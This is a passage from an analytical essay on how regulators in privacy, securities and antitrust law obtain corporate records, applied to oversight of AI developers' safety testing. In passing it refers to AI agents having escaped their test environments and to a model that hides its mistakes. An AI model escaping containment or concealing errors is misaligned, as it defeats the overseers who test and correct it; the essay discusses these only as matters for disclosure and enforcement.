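In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing the hackers' felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and 200 hours of community service and fined him $50,000. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025, in an opinion reprinted in the *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026).

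Sullivan argued that he personally had no duty to tell the FTC anything. The court replied that Uber had such a duty, and that someone who wilfully causes a company to break its duty can be guilty of obstruction. It did not decide whether an employee without a personal duty would commit obstruction just by keeping quiet. The court also rejected his argument that the agreement with the hackers had made their break-in lawful after the fact.

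He also wanted the jury instructed to decide separately whether his conduct had a sufficient connection, or "nexus", to the FTC's investigation. The appeals court held that its precedents did not require that instruction. The government later conceded that the crime does require a nexus, but the US Supreme Court declined to review the case in June 2026, as MLex's *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction* (2026) reported.

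The ruling should worry anyone at an AI lab who is tempted to hide an incident from the lawyers answering an FTC demand. It would matter less before an investigation begins, because the obstruction statute used against Sullivan applies only to pending federal agency proceedings. The statute would also not cover a demand from Alabama or Texas, although states have their own penalties.

### Why Facebook's outside assessments missed Cambridge Analytica

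Facebook was already under an FTC order when it had its worst privacy scandal. In 2012 it settled allegations that it had misled users about how much of their data it shared with other companies' apps. The resulting order was a rule set in advance for one company. It banned further deception and required a reasonable privacy programme, which an outside firm had to assess every two years.

An app developer collected data on about 87 million Facebook users, many of whom had never used the app but were friends of people who had. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, later obtained the data. According to MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*, Facebook knew about the transfer in 2015. Yet the accounting firm PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had operated "with sufficient effectiveness" throughout the two years ending in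 February 2017.

PwC based its opinion on the privacy programme as Facebook's management had described it. According to a letter about the 2013 assessment, published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2018), nine assertions and 61 supporting controls defined the programme. An assessor can check that a control works as described without asking whether it protects anyone. Suppose one control was that every app developer must accept Facebook's rules. PwC could confirm that each developer had clicked "agree", even if one of them was passing data to a political consultancy. The FTC later alleged that Facebook generally didn't screen developers before giving them data, and often let its financial interests decide how it enforced its rules.

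Outsiders couldn't easily have spotted the weakness. The 2017 assessment became public, with redactions, only after the scandal, when EPIC requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. By then, reporters and a former Cambridge Analytica employee had revealed what it missed.

In July 2019, after a year-long investigation, the FTC announced a new settlement with Facebook that included a $5 billion penalty, about 9% of the company's 2018 revenue. The commissioners approved it by three votes to two. *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons and Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips* (Simons, Phillips and Wilson, 2019), the majority's defence of the deal, argued that the settlement far exceeded what the agency could expect to win after years of litigation. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

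The new terms, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), require Facebook to create many of the records an investigator would want:

- Before introducing or changing any product, the company must review the privacy risks and record its decision.
- If the risk is material, it must write a report that includes any safeguards it knew about but did not use, with its reasons.
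- If it confirms that an outside developer has misused the data of 500 or more users, it must document the incident and send the record to the FTC within 30 days.
- The outside assessor must gather its own evidence, keep its documents for five years and give them to the FTC within ten days of a request. It can't withhold any of them as privileged.

A record of rejected safeguards would be particularly useful in an AI investigation. If a lab considered cutting a hacking test off from the internet but decided against it, a similar rule would require the lab to write down why. Investigators could then see whether the lab had misunderstood the risk or accepted it to save time.

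The order still has gaps. Facebook can withhold privileged material from the assessor, although the assessor can't withhold anything from the FTC. Facebook has to report misuse only when it has confirmed the incident, so an incident it never investigates may go unreported. But the new assessments seem to have been more critical. In May 2023 the FTC said the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the company's privacy programme, and it proposed stricter terms, which Meta opposed.

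The FTC began with a general ban and ended by writing detailed rules for Facebook. This took most of a decade, and the rules did not apply to Facebook's competitors.

### Assessments that companies must write but show only on request

Some privacy laws similarly require every company that uses data in risky ways to assess the risks in advance, though the company normally keeps the assessment in its own files. This requirement addresses the main weakness of Texas's AI law, under which a company can truthfully answer a demand by saying that it has no risk assessment.

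Texas itself uses this approach for privacy. The state's Data Privacy and Security Act, in force since July 2024, requires an assessment when a company sells personal data, targets advertising or handles sensitive information such as health data. Under *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 541.105*, the company must consider consumers' reasonable expectations and its relationship with them. *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 541.153* (2023) lets the attorney general demand any assessment that is relevant to an investigation. He needs reasonable cause to do so, so he can't collect assessments from a whole industry just to see what they contain.

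The assessment stays confidential, so the public never sees it, and showing it to the attorney general doesn't waive privilege. A company can therefore write frankly about a risk with less fear that the document will reach private plaintiffs.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, requires a company to write an assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk to people. The company must describe what it plans to do, explain why it is necessary, and set out the risks and safeguards. Regulators can order it to hand over the assessment without waiting for a complaint. If the company concludes that the risk would remain high even with safeguards, it must consult the regulator before it starts. But the company judges the remaining risk itself, so it can avoid the consultation by deciding that its safeguards are good enough.

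California's newer rules, in force since January 2026, also require companies to tell the state's privacy agency how many assessments they have done and for which kinds of activity. An executive must vouch for the information under penalty of perjury. The agency or the attorney general can then ask for the full assessments, which the company must provide within 30 days.

| | What the company must write | What the regulator gets without asking | What the regulator can ask for |
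|---|---|---|---|
| Texas privacy law | An assessment of certain risky uses of data | Nothing | Any assessment relevant to an investigation, given reasonable cause |
| GDPR | An assessment of high-risk uses | A consultation if the company thinks the risk is still high | Any assessment |
| California's rules | An assessment of uses that pose a significant risk | The number and types of assessments, with a sworn statement | Any assessment, within 30 days |
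| Facebook's 2019 order | A review of every new or changed product | Reports of confirmed misuse affecting 500 or more users | Quarterly privacy reports and the assessor's documents |

There is little evidence of how often regulators request assessments. The Texas Attorney General's Office reported that in about a year it had investigated the data practices of more than 200 companies, received over 2,000 privacy complaints and sent dozens of violation notices. It did not say how many assessments it had requested or what it had learned from them. European regulators don't appear to publish a combined count either. California has no results yet because its first filings are not due until April 2028.

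This leaves the dispute over Waldman's claim largely unsettled. If regulators rarely read the assessments, companies have little reason to make them more than a formality. But an assessment that nobody outside the company reads could still prevent harm if writing it makes an engineer notice a problem. Confidentiality makes it hard for researchers to find out which happens more often.

One example of what a regulator can learn comes from the UK, which has kept the GDPR's assessment requirement since leaving the European Union. In 2023 Snap added a chatbot called My AI to its messaging app Snapchat, which many teenagers use. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British privacy regulator, examined the company's risk assessment and provisionally found that Snap had not adequately considered the risks, particularly to children. Snap carried out a more thorough assessment, and the regulator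 closed the case in May 2024 without a penalty.

The regulator could criticise Snap's risk assessment because the law required one before the launch and set out what it must contain. Snap did the assessment in time, but the regulator did not have to approve it before the chatbot launched. By the time of the provisional finding in October 2023, the chatbot had been available to all British users for about six months.

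## What does securities enforcement show?

Since the 1930s, American securities law has required companies to create records before any investigation begins, so SEC investigators rarely start with none. A company with publicly traded shares must publish audited accounts every year, describe the main risks to its business and keep accurate records of its transactions. Stockbrokers must also keep copies of their business communications.

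Suppose the SEC suspects a software company of reporting sales that never happened. The SEC's staff can read the company's published accounts before contacting anyone, then demand the ledger and the auditor's working papers. By the time they ask for emails, they know which quarter and which customers to ask about. The company can't reply that it keeps no ledger, but under Texas's AI law a developer can reply that it keeps no records of its safety tests.

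### When a missing message is the violation

The SEC's biggest recent campaign over records was about text messages. Rule 17a-4(b)(4) requires brokers to keep all communications relating to their "business as such". The phrase has been in the rule since 1961, and the SEC has never defined it, according to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*. Firms archived company email, and many told staff not to discuss business on other channels. The industry calls messages on those channels "off-channel".

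JPMorgan's brokerage was the first to pay, with $125 million in December 2021. The SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021) describes how employees, including the senior supervisors responsible for enforcing the firm's policy, discussed business by text, WhatsApp and personal email from at least January 2018 to November 2020. The firm preserved none of these messages. During those years the SEC sent it subpoenas and informal requests in numerous investigations, and the firm frequently answered without searching employees' phones. It admitted that investigators had received some evidence late and lost some permanently.

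The SEC then looked at other firms and charged sixteen of them in September 2022, after the firms had collected messages from the phones of a sample of bankers and traders. It found the same habit at all sixteen, which paid more than $1.1 billion in total (SEC, 2022). Another 26 firms agreed to pay $392.75 million in August 2024, and three of them got lower penalties for reporting themselves (SEC, *Twenty-Six Firms to Pay More Than $390 Million Combined*, 2024). The last large group, of twelve firms, settled for $63.1 million in January 2025.

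The SEC (2026) later put the total at 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties, or about $24 million per action. BCLP's *SEC Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Sweep Continues* quotes an earlier SEC count of more than 100 firms. That count is presumably higher because one action can cover several firms.

The SEC did not have to prove what any missing message said, because failing to keep it was the violation. In the earlier model of when a test is worth running, the consequence of having no record (*A*) was a vague suspicion of carelessness. For the largest banks, it was a $125 million penalty. A similar rule for AI developers could penalise a lab for losing the transcripts of a hacking test, even if nobody could show that they contained anything bad. But a rule like this covers only written messages, so a trader can still avoid leaving a record by talking to a colleague in person.

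### Did the missing messages harm anyone?

Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, objected to the campaign in September 2024 by dissenting from a case against Qatalyst, a small investment bank that had been working on the problem for at least sixteen years. Morgan Lewis' *The SEC's Recent Off-Channel Communications Settlements Create More Uncertainty* (2024) notes that Qatalyst had disciplined employees who broke its policies, and that the SEC did not explain in its order what more the bank should have done. The commissioners doubted that firms had "an achievable path to compliance".

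Paul Atkins, who became SEC chairman in 2025, agreed with them. In a speech that Mondo Visione reposted, he said such cases had used resources "not commensurate with any measure of investor harm". In its April 2026 results, the SEC said the campaign was based on a misreading of the law and had "identified no direct investor harm".

This criticism is a little unfair, since nobody can easily show what a lost message would have revealed. Still, the SEC saw some of the messages because firms had collected them from employees' phones. If those messages had shown serious fraud, the SEC would presumably have brought fraud charges.

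One case does link texting to fraud. The SEC alleges that salespeople at Arete Wealth Management used texts to hide that they were selling customers an oil and gas investment, which turned out to be fraudulent. In February 2026, a federal judge threw out the theory that hiding the sales in texts was itself a fraud but let the record-keeping charge go ahead (Choe and Patrone, 2026, *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss*). The judge replied that "the rules say what they say" to Arete's argument that the rule was too vague and that the whole industry had ignored it.

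The campaign probably changed what firms did. Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* reports that firms made more effort to comply because of it, and Holland & Knight (2025) quote a defender of the campaign who called this change in behaviour the best measure of its success. These are impressions from people in the field, and nobody appears to have published a count of how many business texts firms kept before and after the campaign.

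The SEC has brought no similar group of cases since January 2025, although it has refused to undo the old settlements. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported that the agency planned to propose, in October 2026, clarifying or removing the "business as such" test. Enforcement has also fallen overall. The SEC filed 456 actions in fiscal year 2025, down from 583 the year before, and Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, describes activity in Atkins's first year as a ten-year low.

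Brokers had the same legal duty to keep records in 2026 as in 2022, but much less reason to fear a penalty for ignoring it. A record-keeping duty for AI developers would depend on its enforcers in the same way. It might better survive a change in their leadership if it named the records it covered, such as transcripts of hacking tests, instead of covering everything to do with the business.

### Enron and the crime of destroying records

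The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after reporters and investors began to question its accounts. That October, as the SEC started asking about Enron, a lawyer at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had reminded colleagues of the firm's document retention policy. Such policies also cover what to throw away, and Andersen employees shredded Enron papers until the SEC's subpoena arrived in November.

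A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of corruptly persuading its staff to destroy documents. The US Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, because the jury instructions had not required proof that Andersen knew it was doing wrong or had a particular proceeding in mind. By then the firm had lost nearly all its clients and staff.

In July 2002, before the appeal was decided, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Act made it a crime, punishable by up to twenty years in prison, to destroy, alter or falsify a record to obstruct any matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The crime covers acts "in relation to or contemplation of" such a matter, so it can apply even if no investigation has started.

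An engineer who deleted test logs because the FTC might ask for them could therefore be guilty even before the agency began an investigation. The obstruction law used against Uber's Joseph Sullivan applies only after one has begun. But prosecutors must still prove what the engineer intended. A lab commits no crime under the Act if it deletes all its logs after 90 days with no investigation in mind, or if it never creates records at all. The crime also concerns federal matters, so it may not help Alabama or Texas.

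The Act partly closed this gap for auditors by requiring them to keep their working papers for at least five years, which the SEC extended to seven. If an auditor destroys papers before then, no one has to prove why in order to show a violation.

### Does the threat of discovery improve records?

In *Litigation Discovery and Corporate Governance*, Gorga and Halberstam (2014) argue that companies keep better records because opponents in a lawsuit can demand them. To avoid sanctions for lost evidence, they write, companies adopt policies for storing and searching records, learn how to suspend automatic deletion, and monitor their own communications.

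The evidence for this claim is thin. Gorga and Halberstam rely mainly on guidance from law firms and marketing by firms that sell document-search services, and both kinds of firm profit from companies' fear of discovery. They don't compare companies' records before and after a change in the law, or companies that face many lawsuits with companies that face few. According to the headline of a 2008 article they cite, 30% of companies still had no policy for preserving evidence, seventy years after federal courts introduced modern discovery.

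Records that are easy to search aren't necessarily more complete. Software that searches email can also delete it on a schedule, much as Google's settings deleted its employees' chats.

Their history of a Delaware lawsuit is more persuasive. The directors of Trans Union approved the company's sale at a two-hour meeting, and none of them read the merger agreement before it was signed. The chief executive had proposed the price of $55 a share without having anyone work out what the company was worth. Shareholders' lawyers established this by questioning the people involved under oath. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had not informed themselves properly. Other boards responded with longer meetings and far more paperwork, according to legal scholars whom Gorga and Halberstam cite.

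The directors in that case were liable for *not* finding things out, which gave other boards a reason to investigate and to record that they had. Texas's AI law, which mostly punishes intent, creates the opposite incentive. If courts could hold an AI lab's directors liable for releasing a model without asking about its tests, discovery might similarly encourage boards to investigate safety and document it. Some of these records would probably be written only to impress a judge, like the privacy assessments that Waldman criticised.

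Gorga and Halberstam describe discovery as a way to check and enforce the disclosures that securities laws already require of companies. They don't suggest that it could replace those requirements.

### How much fraud do investigators miss?

Most corporate fraud seems to escape detection, even though companies must keep books and have their accounts audited. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2024) estimates how much goes undetected by using the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen. Andersen's former clients had to hire new auditors, and investors and the press scrutinized them unusually closely. If these companies were no more dishonest than others, ordinary scrutiny would have missed any extra fraud found at them. For example, if the extra scrutiny exposed fraud at three times the usual rate, ordinary scrutiny must catch at most a third of it.

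"How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?" estimates that about a third of corporate frauds are normally detected, and that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in a given year, with a likely range of 7% to 14%. The estimates draw on the extra scrutiny that Arthur Andersen's former clients faced after the auditor collapsed. The real share of companies committing fraud could be higher, since that scrutiny probably missed some frauds, or lower if Andersen's clients were worse than average to begin with.

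The SEC also finds few of the frauds that do come to light. An earlier paper by the same three economists, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), traced who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17% of detections, the media for 13%, auditors for 10% and the SEC for 7%. The SEC's subpoenas are still useful, because an investigator can prove a case that a journalist has only hinted at. But these figures suggest that an agency with strong powers to demand records still relies on others to tell it where to look, as OpenAI's investigators relied on Hugging Face.

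The public often doesn't hear about the investigations either. In *Undisclosed SEC Investigations*, Blackburne, Kepler and colleagues (2021) obtained previously secret data on every investigation the SEC closed between 2000 and 2017, and found that companies initially disclosed only 19% of them. The hidden investigations mattered to investors because companies under investigation went on to perform worse. Executives and other insiders kept trading, and sold unusually heavily during the undisclosed investigations that ended worst. The SEC still closes far more investigations than it turns into cases. Its 2025 results leave out 1,095 matters it investigated and then closed.

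If AI developers disclosed investigators' demands as rarely as companies in securities investigations do, the public would hear about fewer than one in five, unless the enforcers announced them, as several did with OpenAI.

#### Powers on paper and people to use them

Two studies of securities law around the world reached different conclusions about whether public enforcement does much good. In *What Works in Securities Laws?*, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2006) asked lawyers in 49 countries about their rules on selling shares. They scored each country on what companies must disclose, how easily investors can sue, and the regulator's formal powers, including whether it can demand documents and testimony. Countries with stronger disclosure rules and easier lawsuits had bigger stock markets. The regulator's formal powers made little difference.

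Jackson and Roe (2009), in *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws*, objected that a regulator's formal powers are a poor measure of enforcement. They instead measured the regulator's staff relative to the population and its budget relative to the economy. On those measures, public enforcement was associated with larger markets about as consistently as disclosure rules were, and more consistently than the rules on private lawsuits.

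Neither study proves cause and effect, since a country with a large stock market can afford a large regulator. Market size is also a very indirect measure of whether investigators find anything. But compulsory disclosure did well in both studies, and a power to demand documents looked valuable only when Jackson and Roe accounted for the staff available to use it. An attorney general with two lawyers assigned to AI has the same legal power as one with fifty but will read far fewer transcripts.

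### Paying employees to report

Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries. Much of the health care industry's money comes from the government, and a person who exposes fraud against the government can claim a share of what it recovers. This reward probably explains at least part of the difference.

Congress created a similar reward for reporting securities violations in 2010. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays the whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money collected. The SEC says it paid about $60 million to 48 people in fiscal year 2025, an average of $1.25 million each. It also received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals, nearly 19% more than the year before. Most of these lead to no award, and staff must spend time finding the few good ones.

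Tips seem to make investigations more effective. Call, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, compared cases with and without an employee whistleblower. In cases with a whistleblower, regulators started proceedings sooner, companies paid larger penalties, and guilty executives went to prison for longer. Employees may be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would explain some of the difference in penalties.

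Employees can help where demands for records are weakest. They can report that a manager cancelled a test or that a colleague described a fault only by phone, and they can tell investigators what a file is called. Some AI laws now include whistleblower clauses, but the SEC's rewards cover only violations of securities law. An engineer who reports that a model can help design a pathogen would get no SEC reward unless the company had also misled investors about it.

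### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's staff agreements

A reward has little effect if employees believe they have signed away the right to report. SEC Rule 21F-17 therefore forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the agency about a possible violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 KBR, the contractor from the privilege case, became the first company the SEC penalised under the rule. KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that they could face discipline for discussing the matter without approval from KBR's lawyers. The SEC knew of nobody whom the statement had kept from reporting, but it treated the wording itself as a violation, and KBR paid $130,000. The rule also covers private companies.

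In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI. In their letter, they alleged that the company's agreements made staff give up any right to a whistleblower reward and get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. They asked the SEC to make OpenAI produce every contract with a confidentiality clause, and to fine the company for each improper contract.

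OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. It removed them that May, after Vox reported that departing staff could lose their vested shares if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company.

The SEC does not appear to have taken any public action on the complaint. This is weak evidence about whether the agreements broke the rule, because the SEC closes many investigations without announcing them. The agency may also have lost interest in such cases. Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's FY 2025 Enforcement Results* lists whistleblower-rule violations among the kinds of case "notably absent" from that year's results.

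### What would OpenAI have to tell investors?

OpenAI could soon owe the public much more information. On June 8, 2026, it said it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public. Wehner (2026) reports in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI had not decided when to go ahead with the offering. A company can keep the draft secret until fifteen days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, and OpenAI appears not to have released a public version by early December.

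The ban on securities fraud already applies to OpenAI because it also protects investors in private companies. The SEC has charged the founder of Nate, an AI start-up, with raising more than $42 million through false statements about the company's use of AI. In February 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the SEC had subpoenaed OpenAI and was investigating whether it had misled its investors, but no finding has become public.

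If OpenAI sold shares to the public, it would take on several duties that don't depend on a demand:

- The registration statement must describe the main risks to the business and any important lawsuits, and include audited accounts. Investors can sue over a materially false statement in it without proving that the company meant to deceive them.
- OpenAI would then have to file annual and quarterly reports, and its chief executive and finance chief would have to certify each one personally.
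- Under a rule from 2023, it would have to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident was material, meaning important to a reasonable investor.
- The Sarbanes-Oxley Act would protect employees who reported suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, as well as those who went to the government.

The duty to describe risks could matter most for safety. A company risks liability if it presents something as a mere possibility when it has already happened. In 2019 Facebook paid the SEC $100 million because it had told investors that others *might* misuse its users' data, more than two years after learning of the transfer to Cambridge Analytica. By the same logic, OpenAI would have to disclose that some of its agents had escaped their test environments, rather than just warn that they "may" do so. It would also have to describe the lawsuits by California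 and Texas if they were material.

Materiality limits what securities enforcement can reach. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put the company's value at $852 billion, so an incident that cost it $10 million would amount to about a thousandth of one percent of its value. Investors might still care about the damage to its reputation. But a test showing that an unreleased model hides its mistakes might matter a great deal to a safety researcher without mattering to a shareholder. Securities law wouldn't require OpenAI to run such a test. The 19% figure suggests that OpenAI wouldn't have to disclose every investigation either.

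The duties may also shrink before they apply to OpenAI. The SEC's *Regulatory Flexibility Agenda* (2026) lists plans to "rationalize" what companies disclose about their business and their executives' pay, and to revise the rules for public offerings.

Other AI developers are in a similar position. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, described Anthropic as preparing its own offering. SpaceX, which develops Grok, sold shares to the public in June 2026. Texas has not publicly demanded Grok's safety records, but SpaceX now has to tell its shareholders about any problem with Grok that is serious enough to matter to the company as a whole, including its rocket business.

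## What does antitrust enforcement show?

The banks that paid billions of dollars over missing texts had a standing duty to archive them. Most companies have no such duty until they expect an investigation or a lawsuit. Google expected both for at least fifteen years, so it had time to decide what its employees should write and how long to keep it. It mostly expected cases under antitrust law, which bars competitors from fixing prices and dominant companies from shutting out rivals. Investigators often prove such violations with employees' own words.

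### What Google told its staff

In 2008, while the Justice Department was reviewing an advertising deal between Google and Yahoo, Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, sent employees a memo. *Revisiting Litigation Alleging Google Discovery Violations* (Edelman, 2025), a critic's overview of the court filings, reports that Walker warned them against frank writing that could be "used against" Google and announced that the company would keep some chats for less time. From then on, Google's software deleted a chat between two employees after 24 hours unless someone clicked a "history on" button (*In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence*, The Star, 2024). Employees could also turn history off in group chats. Google told employees in training that chat was "better than email" because the company did not retain it.

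Google also told employees to avoid words such as "crush", "kill" and "block" when they wrote about competition, according to the Justice Department's 2020 complaint. A lot of this is ordinary legal advice, since a salesman who writes that a product will "kill" a rival usually means only that customers will like it. But careful wording also makes records harder to search. If an AI lab taught its engineers to write "unexpected tool use" instead of "escape", an investigator who searched for "escape" would miss those records.

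A third habit was to copy a lawyer on a sensitive email and mark it privileged. According to Edelman, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, admitted doing this when he wanted confidentiality and was not "really seeking legal advice". Privilege doesn't cover such an email, but the people sorting millions of documents for a lawsuit may withhold it. Opponents then have to challenge the label without having read the email. In the advertising case, Google eventually withdrew or reduced its privilege claims on more than 40,000 documents.

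Google has denied mishandling evidence. Deleting chats was lawful whenever the company had no reason to expect a case in which they would matter. It got into legal trouble because it kept deleting them after cases had begun.

### How three judges responded

Epic Games, maker of the video game *Fortnite*, sued Google in August 2020 over its control of the Android app store. Google told the employees involved to save relevant chats but let each of them decide which chats were relevant, and the chat software kept automatically deleting the rest. Google stopped the automatic deletion for these employees only in 2023.

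Judge James Donato held a hearing on the missing chats and ruled in March 2023 that Google could have saved all of them but chose not to. A later order by the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) cites his finding that Google "willfully failed to preserve" relevant business messages. He ordered Google to pay its opponents' legal fees for pursuing the issue. At the trial he called its conduct "a frontal assault on the fair administration of justice" and told jurors they could, but need not, assume the lost chats would have hurt Google. In December 2023 the jury found that Google had an unlawful monopoly over its app store and the store's billing service, as Dechert's *Historic Jury Verdict Finds Google Monopolized Google Play Store* (2023) describes. An appeals court upheld the verdict in 2025.

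Judge Amit Mehta, who decided the Justice Department's case about Google's search engine, wrote in August 2024 that he was "taken aback" by how hard Google tried to avoid leaving a written record for regulators and opponents in court. He thought this explained why the case lacked the blatantly anticompetitive emails that had hurt Microsoft in its own antitrust trial in the 1990s. He imposed no sanction, because the remaining evidence already proved most of the government's case, but he warned that Google "may not be so lucky" next time.

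Google's lost chats came up again in the Justice Department's advertising technology case, which Judge Leonie Brinkema decided in April 2025. She wrote that Google's disregard of the rules on evidence "may well be sanctionable" (quoted in Edelman, *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation*). But she too found that the surviving documents and testimony were enough to decide the case, and she did not punish Google for the lost chats.

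| Case | Who decided it | Sanction for the lost chats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| App store (Epic) | A jury, under Judge Donato, 2023 | Opponents' legal costs on the issue, and a permitted adverse inference | Google lost |
| Search | Judge Mehta, 2024 | None | Google lost on most of the case |
| Advertising technology | Judge Brinkema, 2025 | None | Google lost on two of three markets |

It is hard to tell how much the adverse inference affected the jury. Epic had lost most of a similar case against Apple in 2021, but a judge, not a jury, decided that case, and Apple had not made the same kinds of deals with phone makers and app developers.

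The sanctions probably gave other companies little reason to keep their chats. In federal court, a judge may allow an adverse inference over lost electronic messages only if the company meant to deprive its opponent of them. Even then, jurors can only guess at what the messages said. If the messages were worse than the jurors' guess, the company gained by deleting them. In the earlier model of when a test is worth running, what a company loses by having no record (*A*) was close to zero in two of Google's three cases.

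Google lost anyway because some of the best evidence was in contracts and payment records rather than chats. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) restates Mehta's earlier finding that Google kept its monopolies "through exclusive distribution agreements". Google paid Apple and other companies more than $26 billion in 2021, mostly to make its search engine the default on their products. Those companies had copies of the contracts, and Google's accounts recorded the payments. When an AI lab tests an unreleased model, usually no business partner has a copy of the results.

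The adverse inference would also help AI safety less than it helped Epic, which needed a verdict. If a lab deleted the logs of a dangerous test, a jury could assume the results were bad and hold the lab liable. But nobody would learn what the model had done, and other labs could not check their own models for the same fault.

### Disappearing messages in American demands

On January 26, 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division changed the standard wording of their preservation letters and demands for records, including the long questionnaires they send to merging companies. Covington's *Antitrust Agencies Clarify Their Position on Companies' Preservation Obligations* (2024) attributes the change to the agencies' concern that companies were failing to preserve or produce some kinds of documents. The new wording explicitly covers collaboration tools such as Slack and messaging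 apps such as Signal that can delete messages automatically.

The FTC says companies under investigation should turn off automatic deletion and may have to stop using some apps. Its guidance also addresses employees' personal phones. Merging companies must submit a diagram of where and how they store information, according to Mayer Brown (2024). That could be one of the most useful changes, because an investigator who doesn't know that a chat system exists can't ask for its contents. An AI developer's diagram might show where it keeps agent transcripts and monitoring alerts.

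Both agencies describe the change as a reminder of a duty companies already had, and its main effect is to keep companies from claiming they didn't know about that duty. A Justice Department official said that companies and their lawyers could no longer "feign ignorance", and warned that failing to produce such messages could lead to obstruction charges. But the wording affects a company only once it receives a letter or a demand. Investigators outside the two antitrust offices, such as a state attorney general looking into an AI incident, would have to add similar wording to their own letters.

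### European fines for obstruction

The European Commission, which enforces the European Union's competition law, can send inspectors to a company's offices without warning. In these "dawn raids", officials search computers and phones themselves, so they rely less on the company to find relevant records.

In March 2023 European Commission inspectors visited the French offices of International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF), which makes scents for consumer products. A senior employee who learned that he was one of their targets deleted WhatsApp messages he had exchanged with a competitor. The inspectors noticed the deletion when they examined his phone, and IFF helped them restore most or possibly all of the relevant messages. The Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its yearly turnover for handing over incomplete records during an inspection. According to its *Summary of Commission Decision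 of 24 June 2024* (2024), it considered a fine of 0.30% appropriate for IFF but halved it to €15.9 million because the company had cooperated. The Commission did not have to show that IFF had joined a cartel or that the deletion had damaged the investigation.

| Company | Year of fine | What it did | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| E.ON | 2008 | Broke a seal that inspectors had placed during a raid | €38 million |
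| Suez Environnement and Lyonnaise des Eaux | 2011 | Broke a seal | €8 million |
| Energetický a průmyslový holding and EP Investment Advisors | 2012 | Failed to block an email account and diverted incoming emails | €2.5 million |
| IFF | 2024 | Deleted messages during a raid | €15.9 million |
| Eurofield and its former parent | 2025 | Answered information requests incompletely | About €172,000 |

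The last fine in the table most resembles a penalty for answering an American demand badly. It was the Commission's first for incomplete answers in an antitrust investigation, according to Debevoise's *European Commission Imposes First Fine for Incomplete Information in Antitrust Probe* (2025). The two companies, which sold artificial grass, got a 30% reduction for admitting the fault and supplying the missing documents, according to Freshfields' *The European Commission issues first ever fine for providing incomplete information*. Fines can be much larger in merger reviews, which companies want to finish quickly. In October 2026 the Commission fined the building materials firm Kingspan €40 million for misleading it in a 2021 review, according to The Brussels Times' *EU slaps €40m penalty for false claims in construction sector merger* (2026).

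National authorities in Europe also punish deletion. MLex's *Philips fined in Romania for obstructing antitrust dawn raid* (2026) reports a fine of more than $1 million after an employee removed WhatsApp from a phone used for work.

All of these fines concern conduct after officials had arrived or sent questions. A company whose chats had disappeared automatically the week before a raid would be much harder to punish. The Commission is considering a power to issue preservation orders in antitrust cases, like the order it gave X about Grok under a different law. In a consultation, some respondents thought existing duties were enough and worried about computing costs, while others preferred such orders to raids, according to McCann FitzGerald's *A New Dawn for Dawn Raids?*. Mayer Brown (2026) expects a draft law in the first half of 2027.

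### Paying a cartel member to confess

A cartel is a group of competitors that secretly agree on prices or divide up customers. Its members know that the agreement is illegal, so they avoid writing it down. In the 1990s, producers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, set up a committee within a trade association to give themselves an innocent reason to meet. The FBI got recordings of their price-fixing with the help of an executive at one of the companies who was secretly an informant. An order to hand over records would have produced much less.

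Antitrust authorities now deal with this problem mainly through leniency. The first cartel member to confess and cooperate escapes punishment, while the others face full or reduced penalties. In April 2025 the European Commission fined fifteen carmakers and a trade association about €458 million for a cartel over the recycling of old cars. Mercedes-Benz also took part but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

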